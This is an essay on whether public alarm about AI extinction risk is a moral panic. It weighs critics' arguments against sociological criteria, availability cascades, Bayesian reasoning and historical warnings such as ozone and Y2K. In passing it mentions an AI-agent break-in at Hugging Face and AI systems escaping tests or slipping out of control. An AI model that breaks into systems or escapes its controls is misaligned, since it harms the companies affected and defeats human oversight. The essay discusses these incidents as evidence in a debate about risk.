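On 18 September 2026, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two columnists objected to the alarm that had followed. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, accused the industry's leaders of encouraging a moral panic and told Americans not to fall for it. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought it rational to be anxious about AI but called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". Sharp could be right even if the danger is serious, because people can discuss a real threat badly, but Hammer's charge is harder to reconcile with a serious danger.

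### The critics' case

Several critics compare alarm about AI to earlier predictions of catastrophe. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of its examples is the claim, from the early 1970s, that the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, half its current population. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution and global warming to the list and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

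Other critics distrust the people who give the warnings. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people who work in AI have mostly predicted badly and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Techdirt's *2024* describes the open letters of 2023, the funded advocacy and the frightening news coverage as parts of one campaign.

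Together, these arguments make a serious case that the alarm is a panic. People have predicted technological doom many times and have always been wrong. The latest prediction comes from people with something to sell, and it spread because well-funded campaigners promoted it and journalists repeated it. If this fully explains the alarm, we can learn a good deal about publicity from it but very little about AI.

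The history is evidence, but it doesn't prove as much as the critics suggest. Suppose that people have predicted 20 technological apocalypses and none has happened. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives (0 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or about 4.5%, for the next one. This is close to the 5% that the typical AI researcher gives for an existential catastrophe. The rule is crude, since it treats all 20 predictions as alike, and a critic could defend a lower figure, but a run of failures can't bring it down to zero. The record also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. And a prediction can fail literally without being a false alarm. The Second World War did not wipe out European civilisation, but it killed tens of millions of people. Palladium concedes that the reasoning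 behind each prediction needs separate evaluation.

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued mainly about how to respond to AI's risks. He thinks existing laws are adequate with some changes, and that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence. Someone could accept both points and still be frightened, although laws that punish a company after the event would be little help against extinction.

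### Five marks of a moral panic

The term comes from sociology. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the British outcry over seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. He argued that newspapers, politicians and campaigners had turned minor trouble into a threat to society's values, and he called the people they blamed "folk devils". Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, define a moral panic as "a scare about a threat or supposed threat from deviants or 'folk devils'". They had proposed five marks of one in 1994, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out:

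- Concern: people worry more than before about what some group is doing.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
- Disproportion: the worry exceeds what the actual harm would justify.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

Critcher's example is the American campaign about missing children. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy in Florida in 1981, campaigners said that 1.5 million children went missing each year. The folk devil was the psychopathic stranger. Congress passed two laws by 1984, and attention declined from 1985 as journalists attacked the inflated claims.

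Concern about AI is high, but it is less clear that it has risen sharply of late, since the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited has hardly moved since 2023. Hammer's evidence for a "sea change" can't show that fear of extinction grew, because it compares answers to different questions. In December 2025 Americans were evenly divided about data centres, and later 63% told Politico that AI had the potential to "destroy humanity".

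Alarm about AI fits the hostility criterion poorly. Many people distrust the chief executives of AI companies, but a good folk devil, in Cohen's account, is a soft target with little power. He argued that the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence in London in 1993 never quite set off a moral panic because most of the blame fell on the police, who were powerful enough to deflect it. AI companies are more powerful still, and their leaders are among the people giving the warnings. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil.

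There is enough consensus to meet the definition, which requires only a sizeable part of society, but Americans are divided. The president rejected a slowdown, some leading researchers dismiss the danger, and Democrats and Republicans have moved apart. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observed that society now rarely reacts uniformly and that many would-be panics become culture wars, in which each side has its own experts and newspapers. The growing gap between the parties on AI looks more like a culture war.

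It is too early to judge volatility, which means that concern rises suddenly and then fades. The burst of warnings in September 2026 was sudden, but three months is not long enough to tell whether the alarm will fade. The longer record counts against calling it a panic. Cohen called a permanent moral panic a contradiction in terms, and scientists have warned about AI for decades, while public concern has lasted since 2023.

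The word "moral" is one reason the label "moral panic" fits alarm about AI poorly. Cohen distinguished moral panics from "techno-anxieties", such as fears of nuclear or chemical accidents, because people can fear an accident without condemning anyone's way of life. The fear that engineers will lose control of a machine is mostly a techno-anxiety. The label would much better suit an outcry over teenagers who fall in love with chatbots.

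### Too much compared with what?

Disproportion matters most, because without it there is only a worried public. Critics of the concept say disproportion can't be measured. Goode replies that it often can be, citing the American scare about LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 a New Jersey official called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today" and more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The next year a study in *Science* reported that LSD damaged chromosomes. Other researchers refuted it in 1971, but their work got far less attention. Goode could call this reaction excessive because there were drug users to examine and he could compare LSD with alcohol, which did more harm but caused less outrage.

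The same method works for many immediate harms of AI. If a campaigner says that AI has destroyed half the jobs in a city, a statistician can count the jobs. But there is nothing to count before an extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. The first figure is 100,000 times the second, so the same front page could greatly understate or greatly exaggerate the danger, depending on which probability is right.

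A person who calls the alarm a panic has therefore already assumed that the danger is small. This may be correct, but it is what the two sides disagree about, and the label is not evidence for it. Borella (2026), writing for a patent-law blog in March, saw "the hallmarks of a moral panic" in warnings about jobs, misinformation and data centres. He also called AI "a sophisticated autocomplete engine". If AI is only that, many of the warnings are exaggerated. But by September an OpenAI model had solved a famous problem about fluid motion, so his estimate of the technology needs at least as much defence as the warnings do.

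Garland gives an example of how such a dispute ought to go. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about moral panics, set out to show that fears of child pornography on the internet were another. He looked at how much there was, found a substantial problem, and wrote a book to raise the alarm. He changed his mind because of evidence about the danger itself, which he could not have found by studying the public's reaction.

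Goode also lists clues that a reaction may be excessive, such as false atrocity stories, words like "plague" and "unprecedented", and unusual cases presented as typical. These clues are useful for judging the quality of a debate but are weaker evidence about the danger, because people exaggerate real threats too. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a critical account of the warnings, concedes that calling a reaction a "technopanic" does not mean the technology is harmless. Cohen made the same point about his own term.

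### How repetition makes a danger seem likelier

Other theories of public fear don't involve a folk devil. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and colleagues, treats news of a danger as a signal that passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, any of whom may strengthen or weaken it. The public's response then has effects of its own, such as new laws or lost trust in a whole industry. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter rules and badly damaged the reputation of nuclear power.

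The break-in at Hugging Face took a similar path. It did little damage, yet within weeks members of Congress were citing it in support of new laws. That may be reasonable. A small accident deserves more attention than its damage alone would justify if it shows that engineers understand a system less well than everyone had assumed. Kasperson and colleagues also recognized that people can pay too little attention to a familiar danger such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses.

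*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how repetition can make a danger seem more probable. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind, so it seems likelier and they talk about it more. Some join in because they assume that others are better informed, as in an information cascade, and some because they want approval. Kuran and Sunstein call this whole process an availability cascade. A reader who remembers twenty articles about AI agents breaking into a company may feel that this happens constantly, even if all twenty were about Hugging Face.

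Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and the campaign that Techdirt describes fits the term. But they don't treat every cascade as a mistake. They say many campaigns do good by forcing a debate on a neglected problem, and they give the struggle for black civil rights as one example. A cascade is harmful when it spreads a false belief, so we have to know whether the belief is false before we call the cascade harmful. Their proposed remedies, including peer review of government risk assessments and a public database of scientific findings, are ways to find that out.

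Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, considers the theory of availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. Yet he accepts in *Availability Cascades* that neither the existence nor the size of a cascade shows whether its subject matters. He also counts start-up founders as availability entrepreneurs, since they too want everyone to think about their product.

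### From how a belief spread to whether it is true

Many accusations of panic rely on an argument that their authors seldom write out:

1. The belief that AI is very dangerous spread through social influence.
2. Beliefs that spread through social influence are unreliable.
3. So the belief that AI is very dangerous is unreliable.

The first premise is partly true. Some people became alarmed because of Coxon's thread or a famous person's signature, while others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, say they changed their minds because of what the models could do.

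The second premise is false. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer because somebody told them, and very few have read the studies. A narrower premise would be correct: if a belief would have spread just as widely had it been false, its popularity is no evidence for it. This gives people a reason to ignore the belief's popularity and rely on whatever other evidence they have, but no reason to think the belief is false.

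Ines, the researcher who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10%, hears that forty colleagues share her worry and raises her estimate to 30%. Then she learns that 37 of them had simply adopted the view of the other three. The forty opinions now give her little more evidence than three would, so she should lower her estimate some of the way towards 10%. She shouldn't go below 10%, because this discovery doesn't affect her original reasons. She should also ask the three what convinced them.

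What survives of the argument is the familiar reason for discounting a long list of signatories: some of them may have copied the others.

Reassurance deserves the same skepticism as alarm, because it also spreads socially. Employees whose shares are about to become valuable have a reason to believe their work is safe, and so do the investors who funded it. A young engineer whose colleagues all laugh at talk of extinction may never examine the arguments. Ball distrusts people in the industry, but if working for an AI company makes them unreliable judges of AI's dangers, their confidence deserves as much suspicion as their fear, unless there is evidence that the job pushes opinion in only one direction.

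The accusations of panic also came close together. Ball's first article and the pieces by Sharp, Hammer, Mueller and Lind all appeared between 14 and 24 September, and Mueller and CSIS both argue from failed predictions. As with the frightened posts earlier that month, we can't tell from the number of articles whether the writers reached their views separately or read one another. Swoboda and colleagues noted in 2025 that doubts about existential risk were common in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, but that hardly any scholarly papers developed them systematically.

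People who are alarmed say their opponents are in denial. Garland points out that Cohen also studied denial, the failure to react to something terrible, and that it is the opposite error to panic. But saying that sceptics are in denial assumes that the danger is large, which is as disputed as the assumption that it is small.

### Four earlier warnings

Scientists and engineers have warned of disasters before, and some of their warnings are old enough to judge.

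On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The eleven signatories, most of them physicists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Governments went on building bombs, but the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though nobody knows how much of this is due to the warning, to fear of retaliation or to luck.

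In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg's group feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they expected to be more dangerous. The US government issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. No known epidemic has come from this research.

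Also in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. The layer is now slowly recovering.

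The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known about the problem for decades before Peter de Jager's 1993 article *Doomsday 2000* brought it to wide attention. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When the date changed, there were only scattered failures. In one of the more serious, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

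### Why a success can look like a mistake

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, either the action worked or there was never much danger. Suppose you think a danger has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, it leads to disaster 80% of the time when nobody acts and 10% of the time when people do. If it isn't real, there is no disaster either way.

- If nobody acts and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real falls from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1), or about 17%.
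- If people act and nothing happens, it falls only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47%.

When little goes wrong after a serious effort at prevention, that is therefore almost no evidence that the warning was mistaken. In their preface, Goode and Ben-Yehuda count Y2K among the worries that turned out to be excessive, because it caused only minor problems, but they don't mention in the preface the repairs made beforehand.

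Other evidence can sometimes distinguish the two. For ozone, scientists measured the damage directly and then watched the harmful gases decline after governments acted, so hardly anyone now calls the ozone warning a false alarm. For recombinant DNA, the best evidence came after officials loosened the rules. Researchers did far more experiments with fewer precautions and caused no epidemic, which suggests that most of that work was less dangerous than originally feared. The scientists of 1974 couldn't have known this, and the delay did them little harm.

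It also helps to look at what happened to people who did not act. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the government vaccinated about a quarter of the population. No epidemic came, even among the unvaccinated majority or in other countries, most of which had vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine can't be the reason. Critics of the Y2K effort make a similar argument about Italy and Russia, which spent much less than the United States and had few failures. That comparison is weaker, because those countries relied less on computers and could use software that American companies had already repaired. Some of the Y2K spending was probably necessary and some was waste. No such comparison is possible for nuclear war, because we can't observe a world that ignored the manifesto.

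These cases show that experts can be right about a danger before it has hurt anyone, and that they can also overestimate one in good faith. We can't use them to estimate how likely the warnings about AI are to be right, because nobody chose them at random. Mueller and CSIS picked predictions that failed. A campaigner could make an equally long list of warnings that people ignored for too long, including those about asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco.

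The cases are more useful for showing what makes a warning easy to act on. A company that fixed its computers before 2000 protected itself, whatever its competitors did. Only a few laboratories worked with recombinant DNA in 1974, and a small number of chemical firms made most CFCs and could develop substitutes. AI companies and governments are more like the nuclear powers, because each fears what a rival will do if it holds back alone. They also have nothing like the instruments that settled the argument about ozone. Escapes from tests are the nearest equivalent, but researchers still disagree about how much they can infer from a small loss of control about the chance of a large one.
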